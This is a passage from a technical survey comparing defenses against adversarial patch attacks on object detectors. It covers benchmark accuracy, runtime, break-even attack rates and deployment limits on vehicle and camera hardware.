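Wang and colleagues report false-positive rates instead of AP on clean images, and they measured those rates on images that contained patches, so APEX's effect on clean AP is unknown. APEX marked too much of the image outside the patch in 5.6% of cases for noise-like patches, 11.5% for natural-looking ones and 19.5% for infrared ones.

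APEX avoids diffusion but is slower than DisPatch, taking 6.9 to 9.2 seconds per image on one RTX A6000. Finding the patch takes 63% of that time and redrawing takes 30%, so even an instant inpainting model would leave several seconds per image. Using eight GPUs lowered the average to 1.21 seconds per image, but each GPU processed different images, which improves throughput without reducing latency.

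The computing times reported for these defenses are only roughly comparable. PAD took more than a minute per image on an A100 in the DisPatch tests, but 4 to 6 seconds in tests by Wang and colleagues.

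## Nine defenses timed on the same eleven detectors

Zheng and colleagues, who presented their benchmark at ICCV in October 2025, ran nine empirical defenses on the same images with the same eleven detectors, which makes their results easier to compare than figures from separate papers. Three of the nine lowered clean AP by 0.02 points or less on average, and the other six lowered it by between 1.3 and 6.2 points. None of the nine ran within the 33.3 ms frame budget. The fastest took 44 ms per image and the slowest about 30 seconds.

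### What the benchmark measures

Zheng and colleagues drew 1,000 images of people at random from the INRIA and COCO test sets and resized or padded them to 416×416 pixels. They then made 94 patches with 13 attack methods and pasted each into 1,000 images. They ran eight of the methods against all eleven detectors, which produced 88 of the patches. All eight hide people from detectors. One is Thys and colleagues' method, and two others, GNAP and DM-NAP, produce patches that look like a picture of a dog.

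In the hiding tests, every labeled person in the image carries a patch. The attacker has full knowledge of the detector, but doesn't account for the defense when making the patches in the main test.

The score is AP@0.5 for people only, so a defense can blank out a traffic light without lowering it. Defenses may therefore lose more clean accuracy in a vehicle that has to recognize many kinds of object. The images also seem fairly easy, since YOLOv3 scored 96.9 on them without a defense, about as high as in the test by Lin and colleagues on INRIA alone.

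The benchmark also includes DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, the two certified detectors, but only in a smaller test that does not report their clean AP or computing time.

### The six defenses not yet described

Earlier sections covered three of the nine. SAC finds patches with a U-Net, NutNet marks blocks that its autoencoder cannot rebuild, and DIFFender locates and redraws patches with a diffusion model. The other six work as follows:

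- Ad-YOLO adds "adversarial patch" to the list of classes that a YOLO detector can report, so the detector learns to find patches the way it finds people.
- NAPGuard is also a detector trained on patches. It dampens features typical of natural images, so that patches disguised as ordinary pictures stand out.
- PAD needs no training. It looks for areas that differ from their surroundings in content and appearance, and outlines them with the segmentation model SAM.
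- LGS, or Local Gradient Smoothing, looks for areas where pixel values change sharply.
- Zmask looks for unusually high values in a network's internal features and masks the pixels that cause them.
- Jedi looks for areas of high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict, and uses an autoencoder to complete the patch's shape.

Zheng and colleagues changed some of these defenses to compare them on equal terms. They made LGS fill in the areas it finds, as the other defenses do, instead of smoothing them as the original does. They also converted Ad-YOLO's patch detections into masks. DIFFender's public code was incomplete, so they rebuilt the missing parts from the paper, which may partly explain its poor results. Zmask had an advantage because they initialized it on the INRIA and COCO test sets, which supplied the benchmark's images.

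### Accuracy, time and break-even rates

The table averages person AP@0.5 over the eleven detectors. The "lowest" column gives the worst result for any single attack on any detector. The break-even rate is c / (c + g), where c is the loss in clean accuracy and g is the gain under attack.

| Defense | Clean AP | Clean cost | Attacked AP | Lowest | Time per image | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
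| None | 92.70 | – | 30.74 | – | – | – |
| SAC | 92.70 | 0.00 | 60.88 | 20.62 | 44 ms | 0% |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.69 | 0.01 | 63.12 | 26.59 | 62 ms | 0.03% |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 0.02 | 75.94 | 46.93 | 459 ms | 0.04% |
| PAD | 91.41 | 1.29 | 76.12 | 40.99 | about 30 s | 2.8% |
| Zmask | 90.99 | 1.71 | 56.71 | 6.43 | 417 ms | 6.2% |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 3.29 | 76.53 | 55.79 | 71 ms | 6.7% |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 4.84 | 58.85 | 18.96 | 3.4 s | 14.7% |
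| LGS | 86.64 | 6.06 | 71.58 | 29.55 | 832 ms | 12.9% |
| DIFFender | 86.55 | 6.15 | 56.23 | 11.98 | 12.2 s | 19.4% |

Four of the nine defenses are slower than another defense in the comparison and score lower on both clean and attacked images. Zmask, Jedi and DIFFender trail SAC in this way, and LGS trails NutNet. PAD's only advantage over NAPGuard is 0.18 points under attack, and it takes more than 60 times as long.

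NutNet and NAPGuard protect the detection of people about equally well, but NutNet is more than six times as fast, while NAPGuard loses almost no clean accuracy. If an error under attack counts as much as 100 ordinary errors, NutNet's break-even rate falls to about 0.07%, or less than three seconds per hour of video.

The three defenses that lose almost no clean accuracy all used patch finders trained on examples of patches in Zheng and colleagues' tests. These finders learned to mark nothing in ordinary images. NutNet, PAD, LGS and Jedi instead look for any unusual area, and ordinary photographs contain many.

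A break-even rate of 0.04% is more precise than 1,000 images can support. NAPGuard's entire loss comes from one detector, DDETR, whose AP fell from 92.23 to 92.10, and a few images could cause a change that small. Even a patch finder that marked none of the 1,000 images might still mark up to about 0.3% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. On a 30-frame-per-second camera with equally varied scenes, that would mean a false mark every 11 seconds. The results show that these three defenses lose very little clean accuracy, but they can't distinguish a loss of 0.02 points from one of 0.2.

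### The undefended score under attack looks too low

The break-even rates also depend on the undefended score of 30.74, which does not fit the benchmark's other figures. Zheng and colleagues give separate results for five of the eight main attacks and six of the defenses. The last row, the average over those five attacks, was calculated for this report.

| Attack | No defense | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet | DIFFender |
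|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 48.8 | 56.3 | 79.2 | 73.6 | 68.0 | 47.6 |
| TC-EGA | 44.4 | 58.8 | 64.3 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 80.2 | 60.0 |
| Thys and colleagues | 33.9 | 52.4 | 57.3 | 74.4 | 68.4 | 72.3 | 51.6 |
| GNAP (natural-looking) | 73.5 | 73.5 | 75.5 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 80.5 | 67.5 |
| DM-NAP (natural-looking) | 71.2 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 74.0 | 84.6 | 81.3 | 72.1 |
| Average | 51.9 | 61.0 | 65.1 | 75.4 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 59.7 |

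The defended averages are all within four points of those in the main table, and four of the six are within one point. The undefended average is 21 points higher than the main table's 30.74. The three attacks missing from this table cannot explain the whole gap, because even if they had reduced the detectors' AP to zero, the average over all eight attacks would still be 32.4. The main table's undefended score may count only the strongest patches, while its defended scores also include the weak ones.

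Using the five-attack averages for both scores shrinks the gains and raises the break-even rates. PAD's rate rises from 2.8% to 5.0%, NutNet's from 6.7% to 11.8%, and DIFFender's from 19% to 44%. NAPGuard's doubles, but only to about 0.09%.

The natural-looking patches barely fool the detectors, so most defenses can improve AP only slightly against them, and DIFFender lowered AP under GNAP by 6 points. Zheng and colleagues attribute the defenses' failures to their training data, because natural-looking patches differ statistically from the patches that most finders learned to recognize. Earlier work assumed that such patches escape defenses because they lack the fine, high-frequency detail of noise-like ones, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in frequency.

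Real attacks may also be weaker than digital ones. *REAP* (2023), a benchmark of more than 14,000 traffic signs with realistic lighting and geometry, found that success in simple digital simulations did not predict how well a patch works in practice, and its results suggest that patch attacks may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed. If so, any defense gains less, and even the corrected break-even rates are too low.

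### What the averages hide

NutNet reduced clean AP by 3.29 points on average, with losses ranging from 1.1 points with Mask R-CNN to 8.4 with YOLOv7. The table shows five of the eleven detectors. Its break-even rates use the main table's undefended scores, so they are probably too low as well.

| Detector | Clean, undefended | Clean, NutNet | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, NutNet | Break-even attack rate |
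|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 97.20 | 96.08 | 28.89 | 86.80 | 1.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 96.92 | 95.56 | 46.37 | 83.95 | 3.5% |
| YOLOv3 | 96.87 | 93.90 | 28.40 | 85.42 | 5.0% |
| DDETR | 92.23 | 86.25 | 4.56 | 66.56 | 8.8% |
| YOLOv7 | 95.58 | 87.20 | 65.14 | 63.66 | none |

With YOLOv7, NutNet and DIFFender lowered AP on both clean and attacked images, so either would reduce AP however often attacks occurred. DIFFender scored 84.26 on clean images and 56.53 on attacked ones. YOLOv7 was the hardest detector to attack, so defenses had less AP to restore. NAPGuard was the best defense for it, with an AP of 77.74 under attack and no loss on clean images.

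NutNet chooses which pixels to blank before the detector runs, so all eleven detectors received the same blanked images. The differences in lost clean accuracy must therefore come from how gray areas affect each detector. The same applies to PAD, which reduced clean accuracy by 0.1 points with Faster R-CNN and 5.0 with YOLOv7. An operator can't infer the loss for a particular detector from an average over others, but can easily measure it by running the defense on ordinary footage.

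The choice of test images matters at least as much. With Faster R-CNN, NutNet lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 points in its developers' test on INRIA, 1.4 points here, and 8.7 points in *AntiStyler*'s test on all COCO classes. Developers tend to report smaller losses. *PAD* (2024) reports a loss of 0.34 for YOLOv3 and a gain of 0.45 for the small version of YOLOv5, whereas Zheng and colleagues measured losses of 1.66 and 0.18.

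### Unfamiliar patches

Patch finders trained on examples of patches did much worse in Zheng and colleagues' tests against AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, two attacks designed for patterns on clothing. Against AdvCloak, AP was 4.2 with SAC, 18.3 with Ad-YOLO and 52.2 with NAPGuard, compared with 59.0 for PAD and 64.1 for NutNet. SAC's 4.2 is far below its lowest score against any of the main attacks on the same detectors, so the main table's averages evidently exclude AdvCloak.

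Retraining helped when Zheng and colleagues trained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard again on part of their own patch collection, leaving out both clothing attacks. The table gives AP before and after retraining.

| Attack | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCloak | 4.2 → 71.3 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 52.2 → 73.2 |
| AdvTshirt | 34.3 → 64.5 | 8.2 → 37.5 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

Over seven attacks, the three defenses gained 15.1 points on average, and SAC's jump on AdvCloak accounts for about a fifth of the total gain. The published results don't include clean AP for the retrained versions, which may mistake more ordinary clothing, signs and posters for patches because they recognize a wider range of patches. The near-zero losses of clean AP in the main table are for the original versions, which miss more attacks.

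Variety in the training set also matters. Retraining NAPGuard on the 60 patches of APRICOT lowered its AP against AdvCloak from 52.2 to 43.9.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the defenses on real photographs, printing 30 types of patch and taking 540 frames with a phone at different distances, angles and light levels. Several defenses that had scored lower than PAD in the digital test outperformed it here, because PAD tended to mistake people for patches and blank them out. This kind of error also occurs on clean images, so PAD's loss of clean accuracy on camera footage may be well above 1.3 points.

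Small objects are another weakness. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) found that PAD and NAPGuard did poorly on high-resolution datasets. PAD mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches. NAPGuard often drew boxes that were too small or missed the patch entirely, and it was about half as accurate at finding patches as it had been on INRIA. The benchmark probably doesn't reveal this problem, because most people in its 416×416 images seem to be large.

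### Patches that create phantom people

Zheng and colleagues also tested an appearing attack, in which they pasted a patch made against YOLOv2 into images without people. A higher AP here means a more successful attack. Without a defense, YOLOv2's AP was 35.4. NutNet and PAD reduced this to zero, and NAPGuard to 1.0. SAC reduced it only to 18.2, and Ad-YOLO left it almost unchanged at 35.1 because it detected the patch as a person.

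Some defenses made the attack worse on other detectors. With SSD, the score rose from 3.0 without a defense to 7.0 with SAC, 12.0 with Zmask and 12.6 with DIFFender.

This test favors defenses that blank too much. The images contain no people, so a defense could cover half the picture without lowering its score, and the perfect scores of NutNet and PAD don't show that their masks are accurate. By contrast, *DisPatch* found that PAD did worse against appearing attacks than against hiding ones and that NutNet was less effective against hiding attacks. The two studies used different patches, so neither result settles which defense is better overall.

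### What the timings can support

The times in the main table come from one study by Zheng and colleagues, who don't name the GPU or say whether the times include the detector. They give a single time for each defense across eleven detectors, whose own speeds must differ, so the times probably cover the defense alone. If so, a detector that takes 25 ms by itself would take 69 ms per image with SAC and 96 ms with NutNet, or about 14 and 10 frames a second.

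Other measurements differ from these, even on which defense is faster. In *AntiStyler*, NutNet added far less time than SAC, but here it takes 71 ms and SAC is faster. LGS, a simple filter with no neural network, takes 832 ms here, although it added less than a tenth to the detector's time in tests by Lin and colleagues. NAPGuard takes more than seven times as long as Ad-YOLO, although both are detectors trained to find patches. Differences this large probably come from the code, such as steps that run on the CPU instead of the GPU. NAPGuard's accuracy is already good, so it would be worth trying a more efficient implementation, which might make it much faster.

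The slowest defenses are slow in every test. DIFFender took 12.2 seconds, as expected for a diffusion model on a modest GPU. PAD took about 30 seconds here and more than a minute in the tests reported in *DisPatch*, and its large segmentation model would be hard to speed up enough for live video. The table is therefore good evidence that PAD, DIFFender and Jedi are too slow for live camera video, but weak evidence about the order of the other six.

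How a defense fills in the patch has little effect on accuracy, so a simple fill is an easy way to save time. Zheng and colleagues compared filling the patch area with black, filling it with gray and redrawing it. Black did better than gray, and redrawing gave mixed results. They concluded that accurate restoration isn't worth the computing time when the only aim is to stop the patch from working.

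### One, two and three patches

To compare empirical defenses with DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, Zheng and colleagues limited the number of patches in the scene, because both certified defenses assume such a limit. The table gives person AP under T-SEA for one, two and three patches, but Zheng and colleagues report no three-patch results for the certified defenses.

| Defense | YOLOv3: 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | Faster R-CNN: 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches |
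|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 29.8 | 27.1 | 43.7 | 41.0 | 36.5 |
| NutNet | 87.4 | 84.0 | 82.1 | 86.1 | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| NAPGuard | 87.4 | 85.2 | 83.1 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 81.4 |
| PAD | 86.6 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 84.7 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| SAC | 61.9 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 67.4 | 65.6 | 61.4 |
| DetectorGuard | 68.5 | 68.3 | – | 70.6 | 70.0 | – |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.2 | 68.9 | – | 71.5 | 71.0 | – |

Adding a second patch lowered the certified defenses' scores by at most 0.6 points, and NutNet's by 3.4 points with YOLOv3. With two patches, NutNet still scored about 15 points higher than ObjectSeeker on that detector. ObjectSeeker also needs 121 detector runs per image at the setting used here, even for one patch.

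The scores in this table come from one attack that was not designed to counter the defenses. They are not certified, so a different attack might lower any of them. ObjectSeeker's certified recall, the minimum it guarantees, is only about 15 to 20% for patches over the object, but NutNet and NAPGuard have no guaranteed minimum.

DetectorGuard adds alarms but never bounding boxes, so its AP could rise from 32.2 to 68.5 only if alarms counted as successful detections in some way.

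### Adaptive attacks and missing gradients

Zheng and colleagues also tested the nine defenses against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of how each defense works. They reused the attacks from the developers' papers for SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, and designed new ones for the other four. The adaptive attacks got past SAC easily and also weakened NutNet, NAPGuard, Ad-YOLO and LGS. PAD held up best, and DIFFender was less affected than NutNet.

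SAC has almost no effect on clean images, so an operator who runs it loses little except computing time, even if it fails to stop an attack. NutNet lowers clean accuracy by 3.3 points whether or not it stops the attack.

Zheng and colleagues say PAD resists attack because its segmentation model is complex, which makes gradients hard to compute, and DIFFender does because its diffusion model is random. An attacker normally improves a patch by computing the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the detector's score. This process stalls if part of the defense makes yes-or-no decisions, because the gradient is then zero almost everywhere, or if the defense behaves randomly, because each gradient then points in a slightly different direction.

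But a stalled search doesn't mean that no better patch exists. An attacker can replace a yes-or-no step with a smooth approximation, as SAC's developers did when they attacked their own defense. The attacker can counter randomness by averaging the gradients over many runs. The attacker can also do without gradients, by trying small changes and keeping those that lower the detector's score. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which Zheng and colleagues cite for their definition of an adaptive attack, is about this problem.

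PAD's slowness makes its robustness even harder to judge. Optimizing a patch against it for 1,000 steps on eight images at a time requires running the defense 8,000 times, which takes almost three days at 30 seconds per run. Researchers are unlikely to repeat such an attack with many settings, but a determined attacker might.

Zmask and Jedi resist adaptive attacks for a better reason. Zheng and colleagues found that patches that avoid the signs these defenses look for also fool the detector less, a trade-off that better gradients would not remove. Still, neither defense is a strong choice, because ordinary attacks already reduce both to an AP below 60.

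## Running a defense on the computers in vehicles and cameras

Most of the running times in earlier sections were measured on workstation or data-center GPUs that handled one image at a time and ran nothing else. A car or a camera site has a smaller computer and many more images to process. PatchBlock, a 2026 defense for such hardware, takes up to 1.4 seconds to clean one image on a small embedded computer. Training the detector on patched images adds no time per frame, but detectors trained this way only partly resist newer patches.

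### How much time a vehicle or a camera site has

Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, 4 lidar units (laser distance sensors) and 6 radar units for the sixth generation of its driverless taxi system. According to Waymo (2026), the camera sensors have 17 megapixels, about 42 times as many pixels as the 640×640 images that many detectors take as input.

*Beyond Crash* (2026), a paper on hijacking self-driving cars, treats a defense as practical if it fits a driving system that runs 20 times a second, or once every 50 ms. Such a system can take longer than 50 ms from camera to steering if its stages overlap, but it falls behind if any single stage does.

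The table applies these figures to one processor that handles every image in turn. It assumes all 13 of Waymo's cameras run at 20 frames a second. The 16-camera site is an invented example, because papers on patch defenses generally don't report how many streams a surveillance computer handles.

| System | Images per second | Time available per image |
|---|---|---|
| One camera, 30 frames a second | 30 | 33.3 ms |
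| One vehicle, 13 cameras at 20 frames a second | 260 | 3.8 ms |
| One site, 16 cameras at 15 frames a second | 240 | 4.2 ms |
| The same site, checking one frame per camera per second | 16 | 62.5 ms |

The detector itself takes most of this time. *AdROD* reports that the small version of YOLO processes 66.9 images a second at 640×640 on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer from Nvidia, or 14.9 ms per image. With a single camera at 20 frames a second, that leaves about 35 ms per frame for a defense, less than the 44 ms of the fastest defense in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. With three cameras, it leaves less than 2 ms per image. A Xavier is much weaker than a robotaxi's computer, but a robotaxi has more cameras and larger images. Even on a workstation GPU, the fastest version of PatchCURE handles about 190 images a second, so 13 cameras at 20 frames a second would need two GPUs. PatchCURE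 also only labels images and does not locate objects.

The delay a vehicle can accept depends on the object. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h and could first recognize a stop sign from 50 meters away. Gentle braking at 4 m/s² takes about 24 meters, which leaves 26 meters, or 1.9 seconds, to recognize the sign. A defense that takes half a second per image could check it three times. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van may leave no spare time, and the system can't predict which frame will matter.

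Surveillance systems can tolerate slower defenses than vehicles can. A person who crosses a camera's view in ten seconds appears in 150 frames at 15 frames a second, and software that checks one frame per second has ten chances to find them. A guard can usually still respond to an alarm that arrives a few seconds late, and a search through recorded footage can run overnight. But a live system must process frames as fast as it selects them, or the backlog and the delay will keep growing.

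### PatchBlock: cleaning the image on the CPU

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, DATE conference, 2026) cleans each image on the computer's ordinary processor (CPU) while the GPU runs the classifier or detector. The defense needs no training and works in three stages.

A window 50 pixels wide slides over the image and divides it into blocks. A larger window produces fewer blocks, so the defense runs faster but locates patches less precisely.

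**Finding odd blocks.** PatchBlock compares each block with its neighbors by their mutual information, which measures how much the pixel values in one block reveal about those in another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is how often the values x and y occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs. If the two blocks are unrelated, p(x, y) equals p(x)p(y), so every logarithm and the total are zero. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found abnormally high totals in blocks that overlap a patch.

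An isolation forest then picks out the unusual blocks. This method cuts the data at random points until each item is alone, and an unusual item needs fewer cuts. Suppose six blocks score between 0.9 and 1.2 and a seventh scores 3.0. A random cut between 0.9 and 3.0 has an 86% chance of landing above 1.2 and isolating the seventh block, while the others need several cuts. The forest averages the number of cuts each block needs over many sets of random cuts. PatchBlock speeds this up by choosing cuts that leave two groups far apart relative to the spread within each group.

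PatchBlock cleans unusual blocks, rather than blanking them, using singular value decomposition, which rewrites a block as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. It keeps only the strongest patterns, enough to retain 85 to 90% of the block's information. This should weaken a patch while leaving ordinary content recognizable.

The second stage ranks the blocks and always selects a fixed share of them. The outlier setting is 1%, which presumably means that it selects the most unusual 1%, although the published pseudocode, read literally, would select 99%. Either way, PatchBlock alters some part of every clean image, as DisPatch does. The loss in clean accuracy depends on how much the mild cleaning harms ordinary blocks.

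### PatchBlock on a laptop and two embedded computers

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested PatchBlock on a laptop with an eight-core Intel processor and on two Nvidia embedded computers, the Jetson Orin (12 cores) and the Jetson Orin Nano (6 cores). The classification rows use 1,000 random ImageNet images at 224×224 pixels and Brown and colleagues' patch attack. The person-detection rows use YOLOv4 on 416×416 INRIA images and Thys and colleagues' attack.

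| Computer | Task | Clean, undefended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, PatchBlock | PatchBlock's time | Model's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | ResNet-50 | 79.5% | 3.0% | 68.7% | 74 ms | 18 ms |
| Laptop | ViT | 83.9% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 73 ms | 23 ms |
| Laptop | Person detection | 100 | 14.3 | 92.9 | 326 ms | not given |
| Orin | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 3.0% | 68.0% | 204 ms | 61 ms |
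| Orin | ViT | 84.4% | 0.1% | 78.1% | 198 ms | 95 ms |
| Orin | Person detection | 100 | 14.3 | 92.9 | 782 ms | not given |
| Orin Nano | ResNet-50 | 78.6% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 318 ms | 72 ms |
| Orin Nano | ViT | 84.0% | 0.1% | 78.1% | 316 ms | 92 ms |
| Orin Nano | Person detection | 100 | 14.3 | 92.9 | 1,384 ms | not given |

The clean column appears to show accuracy without any defense. The paper describes PatchBlock's loss of clean accuracy as minimal but doesn't report clean accuracy with the defense running, so the share of images that must be attacked for the defense to break even can't be calculated. For the ViT, that share would be about 1.3% if the defense lowered clean accuracy by 1 point, and about 6% if it lowered it by 5 points.

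The person-detection scores deserve some suspicion because the test may have included very few people. The scores are identical on all three computers, and the exact scores of 14.28 and 92.86 are what 2 and 13 correct answers out of 14 would give. On CASIA, a second dataset of people walking, the undefended score of 17.07 matches 7 out of 41. Multiples of these numbers would also fit. The classification results are more trustworthy because they rest on 1,000 images, but one is odd. Against a second attack, LAVAN, the defended ViT scored 83.2% on the Orin Nano and about 73% on the other two computers, a far larger difference than the 1% variation that Chattopadhyay and colleagues expect from random sampling.

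All of these attacks targeted only the model, not PatchBlock. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might reduce PatchBlock's robustness. For example, the attacker could look for patches whose mutual information with their surroundings is ordinary.

### Three frames a second

The paper describes its person-detection runtimes as "within feasible limits for real-time applications". The laptop takes 326 ms per image, so it handles about 3 frames a second. The Orin handles 1.3 and the Orin Nano 0.7, or one frame in 42 from a 30-frame-per-second camera. A car at 50 km/h travels 19 meters while the Orin Nano processes one image.

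These figures cover only the CPU's work, so the total time to process a frame also includes the detector's. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that the system would keep its throughput because the CPU and GPU can work at the same time, but this holds only if the CPU keeps up with the GPU. On the laptop, the GPU could classify 56 images a second with ResNet-50, while PatchBlock supplies about 14, so the GPU would be idle three quarters of the time.

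PatchBlock proposes closing this gap by having the CPU clean two to four images at once. That works only if the CPU can clean four images in about the time it needs for one, but PatchBlock already spreads the work on a single image over parallel processes, which may leave little capacity for more images. Even then, each image would still be delayed by at least 74 ms.

PatchBlock compares each block of the image only with its neighbors, which takes about 60 ms on the laptop. Comparing each block with the whole image took about 250 ms. Even the faster comparison alone takes nearly twice the frame budget. Running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, so a 640×640 image would probably take the laptop at least 750 ms.

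Energy is another limit on small devices. Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate that PatchBlock uses 15.8 joules per batch, compared with 48.9 for Jedi. With the largest batch they describe, four images, PatchBlock would use about 4 joules per image. Cleaning 30 images a second at that rate would draw roughly 120 watts, which is a lot for a computer built into a camera.

PatchBlock could still suit a surveillance camera that checks about one frame every second and a half, provided that people stay in view for several seconds and the detector can share the Orin Nano with PatchBlock.

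### Training the detector on patched images

Adversarial training adds no time per frame, but it takes training time and usually lowers clean accuracy. In the SAC paper's tests, an earlier form of it lowered clean AP on COCO by 8.8 points.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, published at ICCV, reduced this loss, at least on pedestrian photographs. PBCAT prepares its training images in four steps:

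1. For each labeled object, with a probability of one half, it chooses a random square near the center of the object's box. The side of the square is 28% of the box's diagonal.
2. It divides the square into 64 small ones, measures how strongly a change in each would affect the detector's error, and keeps the half with the strongest effect.
3. It shifts the pixels in the remaining squares by up to a quarter of their full range, in the direction that increases the error.
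4. It shifts every pixel of the image by up to 4/255, a change too faint to see.

The calculation that updates the attack also updates the detector, which saves a separate pass through the network.

The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP@0.5 for detecting people. The attacker knew how each defense worked. The last three columns use computer-generated images of a person, first in ordinary form and then in clothing covered with an adversarial texture. AdvOD is an earlier training method that uses only faint noise over the whole image.

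| Defense | INRIA, clean | INRIA, patch | Generated, clean | Texture (AdvTexture) | Camouflage texture (AdvCaT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 81.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| AdvOD | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

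PBCAT loses 0.8 points on clean INRIA images and gains 40.3 under the patch attack, so the gain outweighs the loss when more than about 2% of images contain a patch. NAPGuard scored 47.0, far below the 75.9 that Zheng and colleagues measured with attacks that ignored the defense. The detectors and images differ, but much of the drop is probably because the attacker knew about NAPGuard. Defenses that look for patches also fail almost completely against adversarial clothing, which has no compact patch to find.

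Li and colleagues used PBCAT to train on all 80 COCO classes and report that AP under attack rose from 18.4 to 37.8, but they give no AP for clean COCO images, so the loss in clean accuracy is unknown. If PBCAT lost 8.8 points on clean images, as the earlier form of adversarial training did, the gain under attack would outweigh that loss only if more than 31% of images contained a patch. An operator who needs to recognize more than people should measure the loss before switching to PBCAT.

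Pasting patches into the training images does not work well on its own. When Li and colleagues trained with square patches alone, AP under the patch attack was 35.4, slightly lower than with no defense. Adding the faint noise raised it to 72.8, and choosing the most sensitive squares raised it to 77.6. Doubling the patch width lowered it to 63.4, perhaps because the wider patches hid too much of each person.

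The gain also depends on the detector. For DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, AP under the patch attack rose from 2.4 to 56.3, but for FCOS it rose only from 53.9 to 58.0.

### The cost of training

Training Faster R-CNN on eight RTX 3090 GPUs took 44 hours with PBCAT and 34 hours with AdvOD. FCOS took 38 hours with PBCAT and 26 with AdvOD, and DN-DETR took 48 and 32. Li and colleagues say PBCAT requires computation comparable to standard training, but they give no time for a detector trained without attacks.

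A developer does this computation once per model, however many cameras run it. The 44 hours are 352 GPU-hours. If the GPUs were equally fast, SAC, at 44 ms per image, would use as much GPU time to process about 11 days of video from one camera at 30 frames per second.

There are two obstacles on embedded hardware. First, PBCAT needs a backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, that has already been through adversarial training on ImageNet. No such backbones exist for the YOLO family, so Li and colleagues left out those detectors, which are the ones small computers most often run. They expect PBCAT to help YOLO too, if someone does the extra training. Second, Faster R-CNN is slow even without a defense. It took 43 ms per image in *AntiStyler*'s tests. At that speed it can't keep up with a camera recording 30 frames per second, even with a defense that adds no computing time.

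### Newer patches against hardened detectors

In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) made a patch against YOLOv10, trained the detector on images containing it, then made a new patch against the trained detector. They repeated this cycle up to five times. Each round of training ran for 100 passes over COCO, with a patch on a quarter of the people.

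On clean images, AP for people, averaged over the ten overlap thresholds, fell slightly, from 59 to 58. Some versions scored 59 again after further rounds, so the difference is close to the rounding error. Bayer and colleagues measured only people, and the other 79 classes may have lost more accuracy.

Adversarial training restored only part of the detectors' robustness. Plain gray squares on half of the people lowered AP from 59 to 52 by covering them, so 52 is a fair ceiling for a detector that ignores a patch's pattern. In the simplest setting, with each detector trained on only the latest patch, adversarial patches lowered AP by a further 10 points on average and by up to 16. Training on three patches per round gave better results, but each new detector did worse than its predecessor against the patches that the predecessor had trained on. Training on all earlier patches as well removed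 this weakness. Even so, Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough.

The newer patches also lowered the scores of 21 other YOLO models that had no special training, so an attacker doesn't need access to the exact detector in a camera.

The attacker has much less work to do than the defender. Making one new patch took about 3.5 hours on a single RTX 4090, while the defender has to retrain the detector, check it and install it on every device. Bayer and colleagues used a simpler training method than PBCAT, so their result doesn't show how well PBCAT would work after several rounds of attack and retraining. Li and colleagues attacked each trained detector directly but did not retrain it against the resulting patches.

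### Tests inside a driving system

Three papers test a patch defense on driving data or in a driving system. *AdROD* has the most complete test, which uses printed patches outdoors and a simulated car that has to stop at a sign.

*AdROD* describes a defense that changes the detector from frame to frame. A small network turns random noise into slight changes to the detector's weights, so each sample of noise gives a different detector. The image also goes through a different random transformation for each detector. An attacker who knows the whole method but not the noise has to design a patch without knowing which detectors it will face. Training used only clean images. The network needs about 10 million parameters because it generates only small corrections to the weights. Generating complete sets of weights would have taken 635 million.

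Clean accuracy was highest when those corrections had a rank of 32, a measure of how complex they can be, but robustness fell as the rank rose. The developers chose a rank of 4.

The defense combines the boxes from ten generated detectors. Running all ten on every frame cuts the Xavier's speed from 66.9 images per second to 5.4, or 185 ms per image. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.6 meters in that time. The on-demand version therefore runs the ten detectors only when a tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame, abruptly loses one. In the driving simulator OpenCDA, this version was fast enough for the car to stop safely at a stop sign with a patch on it.

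However, the tracker starts the defense only when a sign disappears after the detector has found it. If the patch hides the sign from the moment it comes into view, the defense never starts. Ordinary events, such as a truck passing in front of a sign, could also start the ten detectors on clean video, perhaps often on a busy street. The continuous version doesn't depend on the tracker but needs the 185 ms on every frame.

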